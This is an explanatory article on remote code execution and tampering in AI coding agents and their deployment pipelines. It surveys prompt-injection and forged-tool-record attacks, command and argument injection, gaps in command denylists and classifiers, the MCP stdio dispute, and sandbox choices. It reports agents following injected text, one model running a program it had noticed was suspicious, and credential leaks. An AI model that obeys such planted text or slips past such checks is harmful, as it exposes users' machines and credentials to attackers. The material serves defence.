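# Remote Code Execution and Tampering with Agent Code in AI Deployment Pipelines

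## How agents and their deployment pipelines can be attacked

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing a series of actions and carrying them out with tools. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI run shell commands, edit files and install packages, on a developer's computer or on the servers where a company builds its software. Remote code execution (RCE) means that an outsider runs code of their choice on someone else's machine. Tampering with an agent means changing the files that make it up or that govern what it may do. Both dangers are much older than language models, but they matter more for agents because the program that reads text written by strangers can also run commands and, often, rewrite its own settings.

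An attacker can target an agent while it is running, or earlier, at any point in the deployment pipeline. The pipeline is the series of steps that moves the agent's code from its developers to the machine where it runs.

### The parts of an agent

An agent's model produces only text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does everything else, including building the prompt, running tool calls and enforcing permissions. At the start of a session, the harness puts the user's request, some standing guidance and a list of available tools into one prompt. The model answers with plain text or with a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as run a command or write a file. The harness checks the request against its permission rules, sometimes asks the user, carries the request out and adds the output to the prompt. The model reads the longer prompt and makes its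 next request, and this repeats until the task is finished.

Some tools come with the harness. Others come from tool servers, which are separate programs that usually connect through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The agent configuration sets what the agent may do and what it starts. The agent also needs credentials, the keys and login tokens that give access to a code-hosting site, a cloud account or a database. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) notes that coding agents commonly inherit the permissive credentials of the user who starts them. A command the agent runs can read and change whatever that user can.

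### From source repository to running session

Developers keep an agent's source code in a repository, a shared folder that records every change. A workflow, an automated job triggered by a repository event or a schedule, copies the source onto a machine called a runner, downloads the third-party packages the code depends on, and builds the finished program. The workflow then uses a publishing credential to upload the program to a registry, a public store such as npm or PyPI. Users' computers download the package from the registry, and some packages run their own script during installation. When the user starts a session, the harness loads its settings and guidance from the user's home folder and the project folder, and starts any tool servers listed there.

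Each step largely trusts the files that the previous one delivered. The two standard ways to check those files are cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters even one byte. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a file, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A matching hash proves that a file is the same one somebody approved earlier, and a valid signature proves whose key signed it, but a harmful file can pass both checks.

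For security purposes, an agent's own code includes a good deal that programmers would not normally call code:

- the source of the harness, together with the packages it depends on;
- prompts, including the descriptions of tools that the harness shows to the model;
- instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads as standing guidance for the model;
- settings, which determine (among other things) which commands run without the user's approval;
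- hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at a set event, such as the start of a session;
- extensions, a general word for third-party plugins, skills and tool servers;
- workflow files, which tell the automation service what to run on a runner and which credentials to supply.

Parts of this list may lie outside the repository. In *Preventing Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*, the developer Will Velida describes his agent, which answers questions about health data and fetches its main prompt from a cloud configuration service. Anyone who edited that prompt would change the agent's behaviour at its next restart, and the edit would not appear in the repository's history.

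### Whose instructions the agent carries out

In most software, RCE is easy to recognise once somebody has found it. An image viewer should never run shell commands, so if a crafted picture makes it run one, the viewer has a flaw. An agent, however, runs commands as part of its normal work. A developer may ask it to run a project's tests, and a comment in a downloaded file may contain the same instruction. The resulting commands are identical at the operating system level and differ only in who gave the instruction.

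Incidents are harder to classify when an agent is meant to run code. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of documented agent failures, records unexpected code execution when code "reaches a path that should not have been executable". That test works well for an escape from a sandbox, an operating-system boundary that limits the files, network addresses and processes a program can reach. It works less well for a coding agent's shell tool, whose purpose is to execute commands, so an investigator has to trace the command back to the text that prompted it.

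That text is often a prompt injection, which is text in material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator. The model receives the operator's request, the instruction files and the contents of a web page as one run of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts carry authority. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* states that any content a coding agent reads, from the repository, the network or a connected tool, can contain such instructions. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks.

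Security engineers have long called this general pattern the "confused deputy": someone with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act for them. Six national cybersecurity agencies give an example in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). A company's agent installs security patches and can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, so the attack requires neither a break-in nor a bug in the usual sense.

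*Agentic Security*, a 2026 slide deck by John Sotiropoulos, one of the leaders of OWASP's work on agents, describes an attack that ended in full RCE. Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, received a routine task that took it to a web page the attacker controlled. The page contained instructions to download and run a script, and Auto-GPT followed them. The agent was running inside a Docker container, which should have isolated the script from the rest of the machine, but the container was misconfigured and the script escaped onto the host. A correctly configured container would have kept the damage off the host even though the attacker had completely fooled the model.

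### How code execution leads to tampering, and back

An attacker who gets an agent to run a single command can use it to run code in later sessions. Unless a sandbox prevents it, the command can write to any file that the user can write to, which usually includes the agent's settings. The command can add a hook there that runs at the start of each session. The harness will then run the hook the next time the user starts a session, even if the web page that carried the injected text has disappeared.

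An attacker can also start by changing a settings file without running anything, for instance by getting a harmless-looking edit accepted into a shared project. The harness then runs the attacker's command when a developer next opens that project. A subtler edit only adds a command to the list of those that need no approval. This has no effect until a later prompt injection triggers the command, which then runs without a warning.

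Code running on a pipeline runner can read the credentials stored there. If these include a publishing credential, an attacker can use it to upload an altered package, which then runs on the computer of everyone who installs the update. Some of those computers hold publishing credentials for other software, which the attacker can steal to spread the attack further.

For this reason, the six agencies want operators to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. The rule is sound, but enforcing it only in the harness's file-editing tool does very little, because the agent can write to the same file with a shell command.

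### Two routes that need different defences

An attacker can manipulate the model into taking a harmful action, or can get malicious code to run regardless of the model's output. The results may be identical, and incident reports often conflate the two. A simple way to distinguish them is to imagine replacing the model with one that refuses every request. This would stop the first kind of attack but not one through a hook, an installation script or a malicious tool server, because that code starts before the model responds or runs independently of it.

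An attacker can manipulate an agent by giving it false evidence instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) examined agents that review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The attack placed text in the pull request that imitated the harness's record of earlier tool calls. The model mistook this forged record for a real one, reviewed a harmless change that existed only in the forgery, judged the pull request safe and merged the malicious change. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable. A filter that searches for suspicious instructions would have found little here, because the model was still doing its assigned task, but with false evidence.

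Defences against persuasion include training the model to resist injected text, filtering what it reads, limiting which commands it can call and asking a person before risky actions. Each makes an attack less likely to succeed. A model's output varies between runs, so the same text may fail once and work another time, and an attacker who can submit text repeatedly gets many attempts.

None of that helps against code that runs regardless of the model. Controlling which files get loaded does help. This includes checking extensions and packages before installation, pinning each one to an exact version by its hash, verifying signatures, and refusing to load settings from a project that the user has not yet approved. These checks give the same result every time, but they only work if the approved version was safe and someone reviews it again when it changes. A dependency may be trustworthy for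 years and then turn malicious in a minor upgrade, which *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) calls particularly devious. An extension can also turn malicious in an update.

Real attacks can use both routes in turn. For example, an injected comment can lead an agent to install a package, whose installation script then runs without further involvement from the model. The Terok paper observes that an agent may write malicious code and run it almost simultaneously, so a programmer no longer has time to read the code first. A sandbox is the main protection that works against both routes, provided it encloses the hooks and tool servers as well as the commands that the model requests.

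### An example project

A hypothetical public project develops a small tool server that people add to their own agents. The project uses two agents. The labelling agent starts whenever someone opens an issue, which is a public bug report or request, and attaches labels such as "bug" or "documentation". The review agent starts whenever someone opens a pull request and writes a review of the proposed change. The maintainers also allow it to merge small changes. Every night a release job, which uses no model, builds the current version and publishes it to a registry. To save time, the labelling agent's job and the release job share a build cache, a store of downloaded packages and partly built files.

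| Input | Who can write it | What reads it | Privileges of the reader | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue title and text | Anyone with an account | Labelling agent | Runs commands on a runner, edits issues, writes to the build cache | An outsider's commands run on the runner and alter the cache |
| Pull request description, comments and code | Anyone with an account | Review agent | Comments on and merges changes | Malicious code enters the project |
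| Settings, hooks and instruction files inside a pull request | Anyone with an account | The review agent's harness, if it starts in the proposed version of the project | Everything the review job can reach | A hook runs before the model has read a word |
| Workflow files in the main version | Maintainers, and anyone whose change gets merged | The hosting site's automation service | Every credential that the workflow requests | Theft of the publishing credential |
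| Dependencies and extensions | Their publishers, or whoever takes over a publisher's account | The release job and both harnesses | The files and credentials of the job | Malicious code in the package, with no attack on the project itself |
| Build cache | The labelling job and the release job | Release job | Holds the publishing credential | The project publishes a tampered package |
| Published package | Anyone who holds the publishing credential | Users' agents | Each user's files and credentials | RCE on every machine that installs the update |

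The labelling agent has the simplest task and the most exposed input. An outsider who gets it to run a command can alter the build cache, even though on paper the agent's rights amount to little, since wrong labels do no lasting harm. That night, the release job will build the altered files into the package and publish them with its own credential. An auditor who inspected only the release job would find no agent in it and no text from outsiders. The coding agent Cline suffered a broadly similar attack in 2026.

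The table also shows why permission to merge is so useful to an attacker. It lets the review agent add an outsider's text to the project, and if the merged change modifies a workflow file, the outsider has written the instructions for the next job that has access to a credential.

### Where current guidance places these attacks

The most cited classification is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) published on 9 December 2025 with help from more than 100 contributors. Its entries, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, cover, in order, hijacked goals, misused tools, abuse of identity and privilege, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents.

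Tampering falls mostly under ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, which Sotiropoulos defines as poisoned or impersonated tools, prompts, models and connections that an agent loads while running. Remote code execution falls mostly under ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution, which he defines as unsafe code generation, deserialisation (turning stored data back into live program objects) or shell execution triggered by crafted prompts or poisoned inputs.

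The boundary between ASI04 and ASI05 does not separate attacks that use a malicious component from attacks that persuade the model. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, gives an exploit involving GitHub's tool server as an example of ASI04. In the version on Sotiropoulos's slides, the attacker's text passes through a legitimate tool and the model treats it as instructions, so the attack works entirely by persuasion. The same three leaders file the 2025 Amazon Q incident under ASI02, tool misuse, although the attacker's text reached users inside a tampered release. *The Agent Incident Registry* handles the overlap by allowing several codes per record. It assigned at least one code to each of the 451 records within the list's scope, and it presents the codes as an index of mechanisms without claiming that they measure severity or real-world risk. A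 team that has labelled a threat ASI04 therefore still has to determine whether the model takes part in it.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) credits the list with accessible, testable categories but finds it narrow and hard to turn into concrete controls. Cisco was presenting its own framework, and the criticism seems overstated for ASI04 and ASI05. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) counts the integrity of tools and plugins among the areas that OWASP's agent guidance covers best. Velida quotes nine controls for ASI04, including "Pin prompts, tools, and configs by content hash and commit ID", which is specific enough to act on. For ASI05, Velida's *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents* quotes seven more, including never running as root (the account with full rights over a machine) and keeping the list of automatically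 approved commands under version control.

Velida's own application pins its container images only to a major version. This is weaker than pinning by hash because the publisher can attach that version label to new files at any time.

*Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* narrows the list to a single coding agent on one computer. It keeps ASI04 and ASI05, and addresses ASI05 with operating-system sandboxing, assuming that malicious content has already reached the model. It leaves out cascading failures as irrelevant to that setting. This omission is reasonable for a developer's laptop but would be a mistake in the example project, where a fault in the labelling job spreads to the release job and from there to every user.

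The other main reference is the guidance from the six agencies, two from the United States and one each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), the American civilian cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May 2026. The guidance groups the risks of agents under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. RCE and tampering appear under several of these headings. The structural risks include malicious tools published under names similar to legitimate ones, and agents that load new packages while running. The design risks include permission checks that a system makes only once, at start-up, so that an attacker can go on using an approval that is no longer valid.

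Several of the agencies' recommendations address these attacks. They advise operators to restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions, to require agents to prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code, and to keep agents in separate enclaves without write access to the logs. They also say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person must approve an action. Ordinary software can enforce these rules. The advice that agents "should consider the trust level of data sources when making decisions" is weaker because it relies on the model's judgement, and the forged tool records described above worked by making untrusted text look trusted.

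The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A maintainer applying this rule to the example project would probably approve the labelling agent, because attaching labels carries little risk. The maintainer would notice the build cache only if they also followed the agencies' advice on isolation and checked what else the agent's runner can reach.

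## Restricting the commands a tool call can run

An outsider's text leads to code execution in four steps. The text enters the agent's context (everything the model reads before its next reply), the model issues a tool call, the harness turns the call into a command, and an interpreter runs the command. An interpreter is a program that executes instructions directly, such as Python or the Bash shell. A defender can stop the attack at any step, but most reliably in the harness and the interpreter, because their behaviour is easier to control than the model's.

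### How text becomes a command

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents, whose names they withheld because disclosure to the vendors was still under way. They found at least one way to plant instructions in each agent. The text could arrive in a file, a web page, a tool server's description of its own tools, or a directory listing. In five of the agents, the researchers could use planted text to run commands of their choice under default settings, without the user's approval. A harness can mark outside text as data before the model sees it, but the model may still follow instructions in it.

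If it does, the attacker has so far obtained only a tool call. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions by the developer of a desktop harness, treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". Some requests are plainly hostile, while others are what the task calls for except that the attacker supplied one of the values, such as a file name or a search term.

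Those values become dangerous when the harness builds the command. Suppose a tool searches a project for a given term. The harness can start the search program directly and pass it the term as an argument, or it can paste the term into a line of text and pass that line to a shell. A shell treats some characters as instructions to end one command and start another, insert the output of a nested command, or send output to a file. A search term that contains these characters can therefore add commands. This flaw is called command injection, and programmers knew about it long before agents existed.

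Starting the program directly removes the shell but leaves a related flaw, argument injection. Many programs treat any argument that begins with a hyphen as an option, and some options write files or start other programs. The harness can reject values that begin with a hyphen. It can also place `--` before them, which many programs recognise as the end of the options.

Command injection also occurs in features that don't appear to run commands. When a user connects a remote tool server, the server may supply a web address for logging in. If the harness opens that address through a shell, the shell may run part of it as a command. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore forbids using shell commands to open web addresses.

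Many harnesses inspect a command string before running it, but the inspection is only useful if it interprets the string the same way the shell will. *AgentXploit* (2026), which describes an automated system for attacking agents, gives the example of a tool that compared only the first word of each command with a list of forbidden commands, then passed the whole string to a shell. The tool never checked commands chained or nested after the first word.

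More careful parsing can fail too. Within three days in February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, needed patches for three flaws in its list of allowed commands. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) traces all three to the assumption that software can tell what a command will do by parsing its text. In one case, OpenClaw parsed a backslash at the end of a line inside quotation marks differently from the shell. The shell removed the line break and ran a nested command that OpenClaw's check had missed.

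Joshi recommends reading each command in two separate ways. The strict reading, used to approve commands, recognises only a small set of simple forms and sends everything else to the user. The permissive reading, used to refuse commands, catches anything that might be dangerous. As a result, users get more approval requests for odd but harmless commands. The recommendation is also difficult to implement, and Joshi's own harness did not meet it when Joshi tested it.

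### Commands that only look harmless

A command can do more than its name suggests even when the harness has parsed it correctly. Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, used to run `find`, `grep` and `echo` without asking the user. These commands normally list files, search text and print text, but `find` has options that run another program on each file it finds, and `echo` can overwrite a file if the shell redirects its output.

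AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), bulletin AWS-2025-019, confirmed that prompt injection could exploit this. The attack needed an open chat session and access to a malicious file, and invisible control characters could sometimes disguise the commands. On 17 July 2025, AWS released version 1.22.0 of the affected component, which asks the user before running any of the three.

The same bulletin covers `ping` and `dig`, two network tools that look up the address of a named computer. An attacker who owns the domain can receive the lookup and read any data the agent has put into the name. AWS made these commands require confirmation in version 1.24.0, released on 29 July.

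Claude Code had the same weakness. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists `ping`, `nslookup`, `host` and `dig` among the commands the tool ran without approval. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, the original report of the flaw (CVE-2025-55284), injected text could make Claude Code leak API keys through these commands, and Anthropic fixed it in early June 2025. Both companies apparently judged the commands by their usual purpose and overlooked what they could do with particular arguments.

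Even a version-control command that only shows a repository's status may run code chosen by the repository's author, because the repository's configuration can name a program for the tool to start. Joshi would let a version-control command run without asking for approval only under several conditions. For example, the command must not contain an option that redirects the tool to another folder or configuration, and it must not share a line with a change of directory.

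### When the task involves running a stranger's code

Test suites, build scripts and installers run a project's code. If an outsider wrote the project, a harness that allows the test command also allows the outsider's code to run.

The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, demonstrated the problem in July 2026 with an attack called "Friendly Fire". Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf added a few files to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and asked agents to test its security. The project's documentation now recommended a security script, which referred to well-known analysis tools but also started a malicious program. The researchers had disguised this program as the compiled form of harmless source code nearby.

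| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Harness versions | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199 | 0.142.4 |
| Models | Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| Setting | Auto mode | Auto-review |
| Result | The malicious program ran with all three models | The malicious program ran |
| Number of trials | No count given, only "numerous times, with success" | No count given |
| Vendor's reply | None reported | None reported |

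In both settings, a classifier (here an AI model that judges whether an action is safe) makes most approval decisions and asks the user only about actions it considers risky. The user saw no warning before the malicious program started. The researchers wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs, Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code but ran it anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained any prompt injections, neither found one.

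Claude Code does catch cruder attacks. It stopped at an instruction, planted by the maintainer of the testing tool jqwik, that told agents to delete tests and code. The Friendly Fire documentation only recommended running a script before submitting changes, as the documentation of many honest projects does.

Without a count of trials, nobody can calculate the attack's success rate. The institute informed both vendors, although the attack fell outside their disclosure policies. The Hacker News (2026) reported no use of the attack against real targets and noted that users had to switch on the automatic settings themselves. But by late August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that Anthropic had made auto mode the default.

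The institute concludes that model developers cannot fix the weakness and that governments should reconsider their push for AI in cyber defence. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees about the models but rejects the wider conclusion. He blames designs that let one process handle untrusted data, run commands and access sensitive systems with only a classifier as protection.

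Mahammadli's explanation fits the experiment better. An agent that could read the library but could not run anything would not have started the malicious program, even if the documentation had misled it. The institute's practical advice is also narrower than its conclusion. It advises against giving untrusted data to agents that can run code or reach critical systems.

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), from 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, showed that the attacker's code need not be in the repository. Hall and Engelbrecht asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The project's software stopped with an ordinary error message that named a set-up command, and the agent ran that command to fix the error. The set-up script then fetched a value from a server the attacker controlled and executed it, which gave the attacker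 remote access with all the developer's rights. Hall and Engelbrecht do not report the model version or the number of trials.

They describe the repository as free of malicious code. The final commands were indeed stored elsewhere, but the set-up script executed whatever a remote server returned, which a careful reviewer would object to on sight. Their claim that no scanner would ever catch the attack is therefore too strong. They recommend that agents show users what a set-up command will run, including the contents of scripts and anything those scripts download. Scripts are easy to show, but showing a download helps only if the harness then runs the same bytes it displayed, because the attacker can change the remote value at any time.

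In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack in which the model followed no malicious instruction. As Willison describes it, Claude Code unpacked a downloaded archive and then ran harmless Python code in the same folder. Python loaded a file from the archive in place of one of its standard modules, and that file contained the attacker's code. Rehberger puts the success rate at 80% with Opus 5 in auto mode. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious process and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the command. A check on the command that Claude used to run the Python code could hardly have detected this attack, because the malicious code was in a separate file.

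### The dispute over local tool servers

A command can also reach the operating system without any tool call. The harness starts many tool servers as local processes and exchanges data with them through standard input and output (stdio). To start one, it reads a program name and a list of arguments from the agent configuration, then runs the program with those arguments. Anyone who can change those values can run a program on the machine running the harness.

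In 2026 the security company OX Security called this a critical flaw in the design of MCP. Its paper *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* argues that the official MCP libraries accept any command without a check or a warning, and that every product built on them inherits the danger. If the command does not start a tool server, the library reports an error, but only after the command has run. OX executed commands on six live platforms, made more than 30 disclosures and obtained at least ten CVE numbers. It also cites more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. The download figure measures the libraries' popularity, and many of those copies never receive a command from an outsider.

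The protocol's maintainers regard the behaviour as intended. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and that the stdio connection is not a sandbox. Anyone who wants to run a server with fewer rights must isolate it themselves. Anthropic, which created MCP, gave OX a similar answer. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes a competing product, quotes Anthropic as believing that the design "does represent a secure default". It also quotes LangChain, whose software builds on the libraries, as saying that application authors must validate untrusted input.

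The maintainers are right about developers who configure an agent on their own computer. These developers could run the same program from a terminal, so the library doesn't let them do anything new. That reasoning doesn't apply when a website lets visitors supply the command. LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, gave every anonymous visitor a session token that let them configure a local server. The web page of Letta, a platform for agents, offered only remote connections, but the service behind it also accepted local ones, and OX Security gained access by changing the request to ask for a local connection. Both applications passed an outsider's input to a function that starts programs, which would be a serious flaw even without MCP.

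Flowise, another tool for building agents, gives OX a better argument. Its developers had tried to validate the input by permitting only certain programs and removing special characters. However, one of the permitted programs had an option for running any other command, which let OX bypass the checks in a single step. Telling developers to check their input is therefore poor advice unless they are also told which checks work. The example also counts against one of OX's own proposals, a list of allowed commands inside the MCP libraries, which could fail in the same way.

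OX's suggestion of predefined servers is much sounder. The application's developers write the complete command for each server in advance and the user selects one by name, so no outsider supplies any part of a command. This requires no change to the protocol, although support in the official libraries would spare many developers from working it out themselves.

People who install tool servers on their own computers need a different safeguard, because the command they run may come from a malicious website or guide. The *Security Best Practices* require any harness with one-click installation to show the exact, full command, identify it as potentially dangerous and get the user's explicit approval. They also advise running the server in a sandbox. SEP-1024, a Model Context Protocol proposal on installing local servers, warns that users grow comfortable running anything labeled "MCP server".

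### Choosing what the agent may run

A designer can give the agent a general shell or a set of fixed-purpose tools. With a shell, the agent can combine programs in ways the designer never thought of. This versatility is much of what makes coding agents useful, but it also means the designer cannot list everything the agent might do. A fixed-purpose tool performs one operation, such as reading an issue or adding a label, and ordinary code can check each of its inputs.

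Restricting an agent to fixed-purpose tools can fail in a few predictable ways. A tool's own code may contain an injection flaw. A tool may do more than its name suggests. For example, a tool called "run tests" executes whatever the project's author has put in the tests. Two tools that are safe separately may be dangerous together, such as one that reads private files and one that posts public comments. Users who miss the shell will also ask for it back, and a single tool that accepts arbitrary commands removes the protection gained by restricting the others.

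When an agent must start programs, argument lists are safer than command strings because they specify exactly which program will start and where each value begins and ends. They are less convenient, since an argument list cannot express a chain of commands that pass output from one to the next. The harness has to support such chains separately or do without them. An argument list also gives no protection if the program is an interpreter and the model supplies the code. These limitations don't affect most fixed-purpose tools, so there is little reason for them to use a shell.

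Many harnesses combine a list of allowed commands, which run immediately, with a list of forbidden ones, which never run. Any other command goes to the user or a classifier for approval. Forbidding commands is attractive because it stops the agent only at known dangers. But whoever writes the list must think of every command that could do the same harm.

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, measured how rarely list authors manage this. They collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public projects that used Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. For each list, they determined which file operations it blocked, such as reading or deleting a file, and searched a standard Debian Linux system for other commands with the same effect. A language model proposed candidates, and a test program ran each one in a sandbox to see whether it worked.

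Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the denylists that blocked an operation missed at least one alternative way to perform it, depending on the operation. One project blocked six common commands from displaying files that hold passwords and other secrets, but overlooked the copy command, which can also display them. Closing the gaps for a blocked operation would take 217 additional entries on average.

These percentages probably overstate how often the lists fail to block what their authors meant to block. Chen and Lin infer an author's aim from the commands on the list, and someone who forbids one destructive form of deletion may not want to prevent all deletion. They also found that authors deliberately leave out commands with many legitimate uses. Still, even professional developers leave out commands by mistake. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of interpreters that a user's settings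 cannot exempt from the classifier's review. The list left out AWK, a text-processing language found on every Unix-like system, which can start a shell.

If a list of allowed commands omits a harmless one, the only consequence is an interruption. The list is safe if every entry is harmless with every argument the harness accepts, but the `find` and Flowise cases show that this condition is hard to meet. Each entry should therefore specify the permitted arguments as well as the program. Lists of forbidden commands are still useful for preventing accidents and for setting an absolute limit on what users can approve. They cannot stop an attacker who can read the list and look for an alternative, as anyone can when the list is in a public repository.

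Unlike a list, a person approving each action knows what they asked for and can notice when a request is unrelated to it. Human approval works best for rare, important and easily understood actions, such as merging a change, and works badly for a stream of shell commands. Chen and Lin cite data showing that users accept 93% of approval requests. A high rate is partly to be expected when most requests are harmless, but it also means that users get little practice in refusing. Even careful users can approve a harmful script, because the request normally shows only the script's name. An attacker may also influence the wording of a request, so the harness should display its own warning above anything the model wrote.

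Joshi recommends giving each approval request its own identifier, so that a click cannot approve a request the user never saw. If nobody is present, as in a scheduled job, the harness should refuse the request immediately, but four of the five harnesses Joshi examined on this point wait indefinitely for an answer. When a user chooses "always allow", saving the exact command is safest. Saving only its opening words allows more commands than most users realise, and saving the whole tool allows everything that tool can do. The harness must store these permissions where the model cannot write, or the agent could grant itself more.

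A classifier can review thousands of commands without tiring, so it may well be better than a user who approves everything. But Friendly Fire and Rehberger's attack show that it cannot be the only barrier, because it classifies commands using evidence that the attacker partly controls.

### Removing the shell from the issue labeller

The example project's labelling agent has a general shell, although its task is to choose a label. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) describes a real project, Cline, that also gave its issue-sorting agent a shell and started the agent whenever anyone opened an issue. The example project's maintainers can replace the shell with a tool that accepts an issue number and one of twelve labels.

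When the model calls the tool, the harness checks that the issue number is a whole number belonging to an existing issue and that the label exactly matches one of the twelve. If either check fails, the harness rejects the call. Otherwise, it sends the two values to the hosting site through its API, without using a shell or other command-line program, so the issue's title and text never become part of a command.

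Suppose an outsider writes an issue that completely takes over the model. If the project has 300 open issues and the tool allows twelve labels, the model can make 3,600 different valid calls, each of which puts one label on one issue. The worst result through this tool is that many issues get wrong labels. The maintainers can reduce the damage further by making the harness accept only one call per job, and only for the issue that started the job. The attacker can then mislabel only their own issue.

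This result holds only if the agent has no other routes. The maintainers must remove the shell and the file-writing tools from the harness itself, since just leaving them out of the model's instructions would repeat Letta's mistake. The job's credential should permit only label changes. None of the twelve labels should trigger another workflow, because a wrong "ready to release" label could do real harm. The agent also no longer needs to write to the build cache, which the outsider used to get into the nightly release.

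The review agent is harder to restrict. The maintainers could give it fixed-purpose tools for reading a pull request and posting a comment, and require a person to approve every merge. But if they also want it to run the contributor's tests, it will execute an outsider's code, and no check on the command can make that code safe. They would have to run the tests in a sandbox, without credentials or access to anything the release job uses.

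## Confining the agent's files, network access and credentials

Restricting commands blocks many attacks, but a team whose agent runs a stranger's tests or has a general shell should assume that a hostile command will eventually run. The damage depends on what that command can access. Unless a sandbox restricts it, the command can access everything the user can.

The model's own caution may not prevent credential theft. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with an instruction to read the colleague's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so a filter for injected text had nothing unusual to detect. A sandbox that hid the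 credentials file or blocked the connection would have stopped every attempt.

### Where each kind of sandbox draws the boundary

Programs open files and make network connections through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in what they place between a program and the host machine's kernel.

A process sandbox runs the command on the host's own kernel, which refuses any request that breaks a policy. macOS has a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt. On Linux, bubblewrap gives the command a restricted view of the machine, while the kernel features Landlock and seccomp limit its access to files and system calls. The command uses the programs already installed on the host, so most developer tools need no extra set-up.

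A container also uses the host's kernel, but it has its own file system and can normally access only the host folders that someone has mounted (made available inside it). Some containers run on gVisor, a substitute kernel that intercepts their system calls before they reach the host's kernel. A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel on simulated hardware. An attacker would have to break out of the software that simulates the hardware to reach the host. A microVM is a virtual machine with most features removed so that it starts quickly.

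Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, compared these methods with their own process sandbox, which starts in about 6 milliseconds.

| Boundary | What it shares with the host | Start-up time | Main inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (bubblewrap or firejail) | Kernel, installed programs, and any files the policy does not hide | About 30 ms | Some tools fail under the restrictions |
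| Container (Docker without root rights) | Kernel and mounted folders | About 300 ms | Someone must build and maintain its file system |
| Container with gVisor | Mounted folders, with gVisor in front of the kernel | About 200 ms | Slower file access, and trouble with some build tools |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Hardware, and any folders or disks the operator attaches | About 100 ms | Needs hardware support for virtual machines |

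An agent may run dozens of commands a minute, so these delays add up if the harness creates a new sandbox for each one, but they hardly matter if one container or virtual machine lasts the whole session. Other delays depend on the work. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, found that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and slowed sequential file reading by roughly 20% to 40%. Those delays are small beside the model's response time of 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, but they could matter more in a large software build, which reads far more files than a healthcare assistant does.

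Convenience often determines how developers isolate an agent. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses Seatbelt on Macs, a sandbox that Apple deprecated in 2016. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland explain in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs and that virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork because this desktop agent is meant for office workers, who cannot be expected to judge shell commands. At first the harness also ran inside the virtual machine, so any start-up failure made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the harness outside and kept only code execution inside. Corporate customers also complained that their security software could not inspect the virtual machine.

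How much protection a separate kernel adds depends on the attacker. Prasakis (*SideKernel*, 2026) considers containers weaker than microVMs but leaves open how Seatbelt compares. Wang and Zheng's sandbox is not meant to stop attacks that exploit kernel flaws. A process sandbox is therefore reasonable for developers working on their own projects, but a service that runs strangers' code all day has good reason to use virtual machines.

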